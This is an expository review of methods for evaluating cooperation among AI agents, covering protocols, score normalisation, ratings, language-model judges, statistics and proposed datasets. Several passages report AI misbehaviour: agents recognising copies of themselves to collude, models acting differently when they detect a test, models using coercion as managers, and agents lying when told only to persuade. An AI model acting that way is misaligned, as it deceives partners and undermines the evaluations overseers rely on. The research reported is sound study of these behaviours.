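In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), an assessor agent sets the tasks, scores the answers and communicates with the agent under test through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Each agent and each test then needs only one adapter. Ten agents and ten tests would need 20 adapters, while connecting each pair separately could take 100. The agent can be a language model, a trained network or something new, as long as it can handle the messages.

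That study tests one agent at a time. A test of cooperation needs more control, because agents that contact each other directly bypass the environment's limits on message length and delay, and the tester may have no record of what they said. The environment should act as the client for every agent and relay all messages. It should also replace the agents' cards with neutral ones. In the Melting Pot contest, the winning agents recognised copies of themselves by the copies' opening moves, and a card that names the provider would make this much easier.

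The drawback of this openness is that the tester can no longer see the harness. Each developer supplies a finished agent, which may use extra tools, call several models or ask a person for help, so the results belong in the open track. A2A messages are also self-contained, and *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) notes that the context must therefore be rebuilt at each boundary. An agent that forgets its partner's last message may have a poor memory, or its developer may have failed to carry the conversation over.

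Protocols are also too slow for training. ALEM can run a billion steps on a single graphics processor in under two days. If each step required a 10-millisecond exchange, a billion steps in sequence would take about 116 days. Agents that need training should therefore connect directly to the rules while they learn and use the protocol only for the final test.

A2A could probably carry activations too. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* reports that version 1.0.1 of the protocol, from May 2026, lets developers add new kinds of data. An extension could define a vector message with a stated length and precision, and agents could list on their cards that they accept it. They would still need a learned mapping to use the vectors.

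Agents that share a message format can still interpret the same message differently, even in plain text. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) credits A2A with a layer for shared understanding, on top of its layers for connection and structure. But *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* observes that the protocol does not appear to require formal definitions of what agents can do. Two agents can therefore exchange valid messages while one uses "done" to mean it has written the code and the other takes it to mean the code passes its tests.

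## How results are turned into scores

Hanabi points, tons of fish and battles won have no common unit. Even within one game, a result of 60 means little until the reader knows what a poor team and a perfect team would get. Testers therefore convert raw results into scores, and the conversion method can change which agent looks better.

### Floors and ceilings

The usual conversion places a result between a floor and a ceiling:

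Normalised score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a team earns 60 points, the same team earns 40 when it cannot send messages, and a scripted ideal policy earns 100. With the silent team as the floor, the score is (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 1/3, so messages recover one third of the possible gain. Other floors give very different scores for the same 60 points:

| Floor | Points | Score | What the score measures |
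|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 10 | 0.56 | How far the team is above guessing |
| Same team without messages | 40 | 0.33 | How much the messages add |
| Simple script that never communicates | 58 | 0.05 | How much the team adds to a fixed routine |

Scores can't be used to rank teams if each team has a different floor. A second team that earns 70 points with messages and 60 without gains 10 of a possible 40 points, so it scores only 0.25, although it plays better than the first team under both conditions. The ceiling of 100 may also be out of reach for any real team if it comes from an ideal policy that sees the whole environment. If the best attainable result is 80, the second team's score rises to 0.5.

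Some results are hard to judge without knowing how random play would score. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models in 22 social games and compared several of their behaviours with random moves. In Werewolves, villagers vote to remove hidden werewolves. GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its daytime votes for a werewolf, and Qwen3-1.7B cast 16%. Random voting would have picked a werewolf 43% of the time, so Qwen3-1.7B did worse than chance. In Resistance, where players choose teams for missions, the three GPT models did better than chance. They chose a team with a hidden spy in 43% to 53% of cases, compared with 79% for random choice.

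Testers sometimes use the lowest and highest results in the data as the floor and ceiling of the scale. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) rescaled Atari video game results to between 0 and 1 in this way. With this method, one very weak newcomer lowers the floor and raises everyone else's score, so it is better to fix both ends in advance for a benchmark that will stay in use.

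### What a gap can show

A gap measure subtracts one result from another, such as a pair's success rate from a single agent's. In the CooperBench coding tasks, Qwen3-30B's success rate fell by 1.7 points when it worked as a pair, while GPT-5's fell by 20.4. The smaller gap does not show that Qwen3-30B is the better teammate, because it solved almost nothing alone and its score had little room to fall.

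A pair of agents may also score lower than a single agent because the pair's task is harder, since two programmers have to merge their work. To estimate this effect, a tester can give the pair a finished plan that settles who does what. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the tasks, two copies solve 55%, and two copies with the plan solve 70%. About 10 points of the 25-point gap then come from dividing and merging the work, and about 15 from failing to agree on a good plan. The automated requests in Yadav and colleagues' study followed the same logic.

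Gaps between base and coordination scores are even harder to interpret. In the survival game ALEM, the language models' average coordination score was slightly higher than their average base score, but the maximum score may be easier to approach on one type of task than on the other. Comparing two models on both scores is more informative. GPT-5.4 beat Gemma 4 26B on base tasks but lost to it on coordination tasks, and a difference in difficulty between the two types of task should not by itself reverse the models' ranking.

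### Total, equality and individual return

When each agent has its own reward, the tester also has to decide whose reward counts. The total return measures what the group achieved. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the agents shared it:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is agent i's return, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average return. A value of 0 means all agents received the same return.

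| Returns of four agents | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 30, 10, 10, 10 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 |

The third group is perfectly equal and very poor. The second is less equal than the first, but nobody in it is worse off. An equality score is therefore useful only alongside the total. The coefficient's maximum for a group of n is (n − 1)/n, so groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. It also becomes misleading when some returns are negative.

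Neither figure shows which agents lost out. In CoopEval's Public Goods Game with contracts, the group average was high, but Claude earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Testers should therefore publish each agent's individual return as well.

Counting wins instead of returns can even reverse which choices count as better. In *SocialGym*'s Bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half of the tokens, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers. Accepting raises both the agent's own return and the total, but the player with more tokens wins, so accepting a small share helps the opponent win. In a game about customs inspections, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took bribes that gained them more than an inspection would but gained the smuggler even more. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and ranked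 first in that game.

### Elo ratings, cycles and copies

When results depend on the opponent, testers often use Elo, a rating system from chess. The ratings rᵢ and rⱼ give a predicted probability that agent i beats agent j:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After the match, the rating changes by

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − p)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. An agent rated 200 points below its opponent has a predicted chance of 24%. If it wins and K is 32, it gains 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 points. If it loses, it drops only about 8.

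*Elo Uncovered* (2023) reports that Elo rankings of language models can depend on the order of the matches and on K, the constant that sets how much each match changes a rating. Recent matches should count for more when rating chess players, because players improve over time, but a fixed language model doesn't change between matches. He et al. avoid the dependence on order and K by fitting the ratings to all results at once.

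More fundamentally, a single number cannot represent a cycle. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts that each agent has a 50% chance of winning any match. Adding a second copy of C changes the ranking. The table assumes that each pair plays 100 matches and that the two copies of C each win half of the matches between them.

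| Agent | Wins out of 200, three agents | Wins out of 300, with a copy of C | New rating relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 101 | −90 |
| B | 100 | 199 | +90 |
| C | 100 | 150 | 0 |

B now looks best because there are more opponents of the kind it beats. The new ratings predict that B would beat A 74% of the time, although A still wins 99% of their matches.

Cycles also occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one between two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

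*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) points out that similar strategies can distort the ratings of agents that complement them as well as those that counter them. For example, if agents must match on option A or B, each added agent that always picks A raises the average score of the others that pick A. A tester who includes five versions of one company's model may therefore reward compatibility with that company's models.

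One rating can also hide differences between roles. In the game Resistance, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B had similar ratings as spies (1,076 and 1,050) but very different ratings on the side that must find the spies (1,296 and 603). A gap between roles may partly reflect rules that favour one side, so He and colleagues compare it with the gap when all players move at random.

### Ranking agents by vote

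*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. Because the method uses only rankings, scores in different units, such as fish and Hanabi points, don't have to be converted to a common scale.

Many rules choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, meaning an agent that ranks above each rival on more tasks than it ranks below. There is no such agent in a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a rule that handles cycles by assigning probabilities to the agents. In the example above, A, B and C each get a probability of one third. If someone adds a copy of C, the two copies share C's third, and A and B keep theirs.

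| Rule | Finds a Condorcet winner | Resists copies of agents | Keeps a winner that two sets of tasks agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (number of rivals beaten) | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze, ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lanctot and colleagues tested whether such rankings predict results, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, in which seven players form and break alliances. They built rankings from most of the games and used them to predict the order of the players in the rest. Copeland's predictions had significantly smaller errors than Elo's, but Borda's had larger ones, so a tester cannot assume that a voting rule will improve on Elo.

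Voting also discards the size of the differences between scores. Suppose agent X scores 100, 10 and 10 on three tasks and agent Y scores 40, 20 and 20. X has the higher average, but Y wins the vote two to one. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether X's large lead on the first task matters or only reflects that task's scoring scale.

These rules also don't protect against copies of tasks. If a benchmark has ten nearly identical haggling scenarios, haggling gets ten votes. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the rules give too little protection, whereas Lanctot and colleagues want testers to control how much each task counts. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, is unaffected by copies of either agents or tasks. But it selects the tasks that are hardest for the leading agents, and on a set of 54 Atari games it based the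 ranking on only four. Testers can check a ranking by giving each group of tasks equal weight and seeing whether the order changes. In *SocialGym*, where hidden-role games supplied 43% of the competitive episodes, the reweighted ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

### Inferring abilities from task demands

A ranking does not explain why an agent failed. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, propose measurement layouts for this purpose. A measurement layout is a statistical model that links the known demands of each task to an agent's unknown abilities. With two abilities, a simple version is

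P(success) = σ(c₁ − d₁) × σ(c₂ − d₂)

where c is the agent's level of an ability, d is the task's demand for it, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. When ability equals demand, σ is 0.5.

Suppose an agent in the door test types the code correctly 90% of the time when it has the whole code, but succeeds 45% of the time when it must first ask its partner for two digits. The factor for asking is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, so the agent's ability to ask equals what the task demands. A real layout estimates many such values together, along with biases and random noise, and gives each a margin of error.

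Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents that had searched for rewards in a simulated 3D world. They estimated each agent's navigation and vision abilities from 69 tasks, without testing either ability separately. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, these estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than overall success rates did.

In a second experiment, half the research team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and the other half tried to infer those abilities from the test results. The second half described about 75% correctly. They missed agents that imitated an understanding of hidden objects by walking to where they had last seen the reward. They also misjudged an agent that could find hidden objects only in tasks with cups, because their model did not include the type of task.

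These errors follow from the method's assumptions. The designer must list every demand that matters and decide how the abilities combine. The formula above multiplies them, which assumes that good typing cannot make up for poor asking. The tasks must also vary the demands separately, which they did not do in the Concordia contest because it had more ability tags than environments. In a cooperation test, the partner's behaviour is also a demand, and if the layout omits it, an agent with an unhelpful partner will appear bad at asking. But unlike many psychological methods, a layout does not need results from a large population of agents.

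### Language models as judges

Open conversations often have no result that a program can check. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), agents played characters with private goals, such as a buyer who wants a chair for $80 and a seller who wants $90. GPT-4 then scored each agent on seven dimensions, and human raters also scored 200 of the conversations. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human scores.

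| Dimension | Range | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | not given |

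GPT-4 judged reasonably well whether agents reached their goals, but poorly whether they kept secrets. When it disagreed with people, it tended to give higher scores, especially for secrets and social rules. Its scores for secrets may have correlated weakly with people's partly because agents rarely revealed any, as the models' average scores for secrets were between −0.07 and −0.14. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated societies, likewise found agreement figures uninformative where violations almost never occurred. A tester can solve this by adding conversations with deliberate leaks.

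SOTOPIA's overall score is the unweighted average of its seven dimensions, so rare failures barely affect it. GPT-4's average penalty for revealing secrets was twice that of MPT-30b, but the difference changed the overall score by only 0.01, so serious privacy breaches need a separate score.

Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. Length is a particular concern in SOTOPIA, where GPT-4 wrote 45.5 words per turn and people wrote 16.8. Testers can swap the order of the answers, use a judge from another developer and check whether scores rise with length.

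Newer model judges still need to be checked against human judgement. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare pairs of replies in social situations. The models could choose either reply as better, or rate both as good or both as poor. They matched the experts' verdict in 43% to 45% of 152 cases, compared with 84% for a single human rater. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the gap between them and the human rater is far too large to be due to chance. Each reply was a single turn, so the result may not carry over to whole conversations.

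The results in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) are much more favourable. On 1,994 items, several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Since agreement varies this much, testers have to measure it on their own material. He and colleagues found that SOTOPIA's scoring method agreed with the outcomes of their games in 92.5% of comparisons, but a game with a clear winner is probably easier to judge than an open conversation.

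Judges are more reliable for averages than for single episodes. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between judge and human ratings of individual samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, but averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially. A judge may therefore be reliable enough to compare models but not to explain why one conversation failed. A judge also stops being an independent check once developers train agents on its ratings, as *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) did with GPT-4's.

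### Runs, intervals and cost

A score should be reported with a margin of error, and estimating that margin takes several independent runs with new random seeds, maps or deals. Suppose the averages of 60 and 40 in the first example each have a standard error of 5 points. The difference then has a standard error of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points. The 95% interval for the recovered share runs from about 10% to 56%, so reporting only "one third" would greatly overstate the precision.

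The unit of analysis should be the episode, because messages in the same conversation influence each other. For n episodes with m messages each, the number of messages is equivalent to roughly

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between messages in one episode. If ρ is 0.3, 20 episodes with 50 messages each provide 1,000 messages but only about 64 independent observations. The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per episode. Another is the bootstrap, which estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, as long as the tester draws whole episodes.

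Rankings also need a reliability check. He et al. randomly split their games in half and compared the model rankings from the two halves. Reliability was at least 0.89 for three of their five families of games, but only 0.68 for economic games and 0.55 for games about alliances and reputation. These last two families each included only two competitive games. A difference between two models in either family is weak evidence that one is better.

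Testers should report the number of tokens used per episode, including private reasoning and the messages each agent reads. Suppose a pair of agents solves 60% of tasks using 400,000 tokens per task, and a single agent solves 50% using 150,000. The pair may have done better only because it used more tokens. To find out, the tester has to let the single agent use 400,000 tokens too, for example by checking and revising its answer.

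## What the scores predict and which tests are still needed

A score with a narrow margin of error can still be a poor predictor of how an agent will behave outside the test. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Tilli accepts that games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma help to illustrate how cooperation fails, but argues that cooperative play in them should not make anyone confident about cooperation in real situations.

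### Why toy dilemmas may mislead

A game with two choices and a payoff table is easy to score, but it leaves out most of what an agent would consider in a real dispute. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) suggests that this missing context can change how models play. The vast majority of models defected when given 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as bare payoffs. Models cooperated more when the games were presented as realistic stories, but adding explicit payoffs to the stories made several of them more self-interested again. However, richer scenarios make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability, as Tilli notes.

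Models' behaviour also depends on wording, even when the payoffs stay the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses two prompts for the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one with the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect" and one in which the second choice is to exploit the other person for personal gain. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate 31 percentage points more often when a prompt describes sharing between friends than when it describes business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications instead of new runs.

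Changes with no social meaning can also affect cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which choice has the highest payoff, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that cooperation rose with the scale for some models and fell for others. The effect also varied with the language of the prompt, though this may be partly because the Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the goal differently. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

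Some results change less when the task is reworded. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions, while the share of free-riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69% to 46%. The new wording therefore reduced free-riding but did not remove the difference between the two models.

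Tilli also points out that models' training data probably includes discussions of the classic games. The models that defect in *GT-HarmBench* may be giving the textbook answer when they see a payoff table, or they may be working out their best move. A tester can distinguish these explanations with a game that looks like a classic one but has a different solution, such as the second of these games from *Same Game, Different Story*. The numbers are the focal agent's payoffs.

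| | Prisoner's Dilemma: partner cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: partner defects | Harmony game: partner cooperates | Harmony game: partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agent cooperates | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Focal agent defects | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the Harmony game, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. If a model can state these payoffs correctly but still defects, it is probably repeating a familiar answer.

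An agent may also not pursue its goal competently enough for its choices to reveal a strategy. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), models chose numbers from 0 to 10 in several economic games. Some small models chose numbers close to 10 almost regardless of the rules. They looked very cooperative in a game where 10 meant maximum effort and very selfish in one where it meant taking as much as possible from a shared resource. In a third game, where ten players could avert a disaster by giving one token each per round, each gave about nine.

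Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Tilli cites several studies, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and colleagues (2025), and expects the problem to be worse in games that look nothing like a model's normal work. The problem is also hard to control for. In *coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, an experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, every model not made by Anthropic used a high level of coercion when the prompt described two agents as manager and subordinate instead of peers. Awareness of being in an evaluation also rose, so the coercion may reflect the manager's role, a belief that nothing real was at stake, or both.

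These objections are strong reasons not to treat a rate of cooperation as a forecast. They matter less when a tester compares conditions while keeping the agents and wording fixed, as CoopEval did with its different rules, because a quirk of the wording should affect every condition similarly.

### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli proposes studying the separate properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. This requires finding out how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measuring how strongly a given agent has it. Her list of properties, which draws on a workshop at a 2025 retreat, has five groups.

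| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, spite, impartiality, how much the agent values future rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind, judging who is trustworthy, assumptions about strangers |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping promises, protecting private information, persuasion, coercion, deception |
| Norms | Recognising and following norms, punishing violations, proposing new institutions |
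| Strategy | Pursuing goals, consistency, finding changes that help someone and harm nobody, resisting exploitation |

Tilli does not claim that all these properties are desirable. Whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. One property on the list is whether an agent responds consistently to games with the same structure, so dependence on framing is part of what the list covers and not merely noise.

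The main advantage of small tasks is that a tester can measure one property with many different ones, so the result doesn't depend on a single story or wording. Small tasks may also be easier to disguise as ordinary work than a whole social dilemma.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) shows what measuring such properties involves. Agent A tries to influence agent B's decision on a request, and A's prompt tells it to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, A also has tools for putting pressure on B, and B sees the consequences in system alerts, which makes A's threats credible. Models sometimes ignore their instructions, for instance by lying when they should only persuade, so language-model graders look for runs in which A made false claims, changed the request or refused to exert influence. Because A is told which method to use, the results measure its capability, and a separate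 test would be needed to measure its propensity to threaten another agent unprompted.

Accurate measurements of separate properties may not be enough to predict how a group will perform. Suppose ten agents share a task that fails if any of them makes too little effort. If each agent independently makes enough effort 95% of the time, the task succeeds in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). If each does so 99% of the time, the task succeeds in about 90% of runs. Many tests would miss this difference of four percentage points between individuals, but it changes the group's success rate by 30 points.

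Agents' properties can also combine badly. In the door test, an agent that waits for its partner to type does well with an assertive partner but never succeeds with a copy of itself. In Khatua and colleagues' coding experiments, two GPT-5 agents working together likewise solved far fewer tasks than one working alone.

Tilli acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. She is also unsure whether the work would become obsolete if the list of properties turned out to omit or misdefine something important. She therefore keeps a role for simulated scenarios. Researchers would first predict how agents with certain properties will behave together, then run the scenario to check. This answers the objection well, but only if researchers actually run the scenarios. Her own example of a property that changes outcomes is the moral reasoning added to GovSim's prompts,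 but the prompt also stated the sustainable catch, so the example does not isolate the effect of moral reasoning.

### Do economic games predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues did check predictions, although they measured behaviour with the kind of game that Tilli distrusts. They tested 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In each of six games, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five.

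The researchers then used the same models for scientific work. Four small teams worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write a report, all on a shared budget. The datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew what a correct report should contain. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports from about 17,400 runs, covering 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

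The table shows how each behaviour in the games is associated with the grades, which run from 0 to 1. Each figure is the expected difference in grade for a model one standard deviation higher on that behaviour, holding constant the model's size, whether it is a reasoning model, and its scores on benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
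|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, where the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Giving more to avert a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Drawing more from a shared pool to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
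| Giving more to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The researchers calculate that all but one of the 18 figures differ reliably from zero, the exception being +0.043. They conclude that cooperative behaviour predicts team performance beyond what general ability explains, but they call this an association, not a cause.

However, the table does not show that more cooperative models write better reports. In four of the games, the cooperative behaviour is clear: making more effort in one, taking less in two and giving more to the group in one. Of the 12 figures for these games, cooperation is associated with better reports in four and worse reports in seven.

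The two largest figures should also be read cautiously because they come from almost identical games and have opposite signs. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both games has an expected change in quality of only 0.651 − 0.520 = +0.131. In a second analysis, which estimated behaviour in the games without using the reports, the figures shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum hardly changed (+0.157). The combined effect is therefore much better established than either figure alone. Another concern is that the prompt printed in the paper for the game with punishment mentions eight players instead of ten.

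Drawing from the shared pool is the only behaviour with sizeable effects in the same direction on all three grades, but its meaning is unclear. Each player draws w units, between 0 and 10, and this determines the quality of its work. If all ten players draw the same amount, each group's output is

1000 × (200 − 10w)/200 × (w/10)⁵

and both groups need at least 50 to succeed. Drawing 6 units each gives about 54, while drawing 5 gives only 23. Drawing more than 6 is wasteful, but drawing too little makes everyone fail. Kumar and colleagues describe heavy drawing both as greed and as disengagement from joint work, yet in this game the disengaged player is the one that draws nothing. The measure may partly reflect a habit of choosing large numbers whatever the rules.

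The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. Each model has about 85 results, but its behaviour in the games is the same for all of them, and the prediction equation has no term for other differences between models. If the unexplained parts of one model's results correlate with each other at just 0.1, the margins should be √(1 + 84 × 0.1) ≈ 3 times as wide. The three figures for the shared pool would still differ from zero, but the link between effort and accuracy would not.

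This is fair evidence that behaviour in games is related to a team's results in ways that standard benchmarks miss, but weak evidence about which behaviour a developer should want. The games could be useful for screening models, because one pass through all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single scientific run. To establish that, researchers would have to predict the results of models they had left out of the analysis. They would also need to test larger models and mixed teams, because every team here consisted of copies of one open model.

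### Does better theory of mind help people?

In the same study, prompting agents to think about other players made them more cooperative in the games. In the scientific work, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in conversations with users.

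Three methods were applied to both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and a fourth only to Llama. The first prompted the model to anticipate the user's needs and likely next questions, and the second prompted it to take the user's perspective. The third trained the model on theory of mind stories by imitation, and the fourth did so by trial and error.

None of the methods significantly improved results when the models worked with simulated users on tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, editing and coding. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of mathematics, physics and moral questions was 83.2% without the methods and at most 83.4% with one. In simulated counselling conversations, the prompt about the user's needs raised GPT-4o's average grade from 7.37 to 7.58 on one dataset and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's grades for ethics by up to 0.40 points.

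The researchers also recruited 100 people. Each chose a personal problem, such as pressure at work, and ranked replies from several versions of a model over three rounds. The rankings showed almost no agreement. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), agreement was 0.015 for the versions of GPT-4o and 0.004 for those of Llama.

Gong and colleagues conclude that better results on story tests do not always carry over to interaction. Most of their comparisons cannot test this well, because the story scores hardly improved either. On first-person versions of the Hi-ToM stories, for example, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 52% at best. The clearest evidence for their conclusion comes from Llama trained by trial and error, whose score on ToMi stories rose from 61% to 81% while its accuracy on the question set went from 71.4% to 70.8%.

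Theory of mind may also have had little chance to improve performance on the practical tasks. GPT-4o already got 93% of the elementary mathematics questions right, and a tutor can often answer such a question without working out what the user believes. A better task would include a user with a specific misunderstanding, so that modelling the user well changes the reply. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that higher story scores bring a benefit, but weak evidence that theory of mind is unimportant for working with people.

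### What a new dataset should include

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* for grant applicants address several of these weaknesses. Proposals must explain who the co-players are, especially whether agents play with copies of themselves or with a range of partners. Some projects may also build deliberately uncooperative agents, if those agents' traits could plausibly arise from realistic training.

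The guidelines also ask designers to consider how easily others can exploit an agent. One way to test this is to pair the agent with a partner that always defects and another that reciprocates, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. The table shows total points over ten rounds of CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

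| Focal agent | With a partner that reciprocates | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 20 | 0 |
| Reciprocates | 20 | 9 |
| Always defects | 12 | 10 |

Both columns are needed to see that the reciprocating agent is the best of the three. Real exploiters are less obvious than this one, so a dataset should also include partners that cooperate only until the agent trusts them, or that falsely claim to be similar to it.

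Designers must also explain why progress in AI will not quickly make the test too easy, and the guidelines suggest a sliding scale of difficulty. ALEM has such a scale, but the language models tested on it coordinated about equally well on Easy and Hard. A scale is useful only if it changes scores, so designers should try it on weak and strong agents before release. Harder levels should make cooperation itself more difficult without adding unrelated demands such as more arithmetic. Designers can also delay saturation by generating new items, as ExploreToM does, and by replacing some co-players with stronger ones and keeping the rest for comparison.

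Given the evidence on prediction, test designers should also name a practical task in advance, predict how several models will rank on it, and publish the result even if the prediction fails. This can help them justify why their results should apply to more advanced agents in complex settings, as the Cooperative AI Foundation asks of applicants who propose empirical work. Because wording can change behaviour so much, every item should come in several wordings with the same payoffs, so that users can see how much the score varies between them.

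The Cooperative AI Foundation planned to organise a community-driven suite of benchmarks and evaluations "later in 2025", but there is no sign that it has released one. Its blog had no post announcing the suite by 9 September 2026, though the foundation may not have dropped the plan. It has continued to support related work. In June 2026 it launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, and according to its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, Lewis Hammond of the foundation still named multi-agent evaluations as a promising research area.

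### Four missing datasets

Many current tests end after a few rounds or show agents only the last few steps. A dataset of long interactions could have the same agents work together on 30 linked projects. In the third project, an agent might learn that its partner says "done" before testing its code. The twentieth project would fail if the agent had forgotten this. A control group would start each project with no record of the earlier ones, and the difference in results between the groups would measure how well agents use their shared history. In some runs, a new partner should replace the old one halfway, to test whether the agent stops relying on what it learned about the old partner.

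**Human partners.** Gong and colleagues' participants compared replies about personal problems, and the people in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment played one game with each agent. Researchers still need a large set of live sessions in which people and current models each hold information that the other needs. The dataset should record what the person knew at each point, what they expected the model to do, and whether the task succeeded. Such sessions are expensive, and a tester needs about 350 independent sessions with each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% success. Publishing the full records would at least let other researchers reuse them.

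**Mixed teams of current models.** A full set of pairings between, say, eight leading models from different developers would show which models work well with others. It would also directly test the objection that separate properties don't add up. The result of pairing model i in one role with model j in the other can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ and bⱼ are what each model contributes whoever its partner is, and cᵢⱼ is what depends on the particular pair. Suppose models A and B each succeed 80% of the time with their own copies but only 40% with each other, in either role. The average is then 60%, aᵢ and bⱼ are zero, and the whole difference comes from cᵢⱼ. If this term is small across many tasks, testers can predict much about a pair from measurements of each model. If it is large, they have to test the actual combinations. Each pair needs repeated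 runs, or chance differences will look like effects of the pairing.

In most cooperation tests, helping a partner never lowers the score, so an agent that helps with anything is rewarded. A dataset could instead match each situation where the agent should cooperate with a similar one where it should refuse. For example, a rival seller's agent could propose dividing up delivery times so that the two firms' lorries don't arrive at once, and in the matched case propose a minimum price that would cheat their customers. The agent being tested should get credit only if it accepts the first proposal and refuses the second, so that agents that always agree or always refuse score zero. The partner should also argue for its proposal over several messages, because an agent that refuses a bad proposal once may give in when the partner persists.
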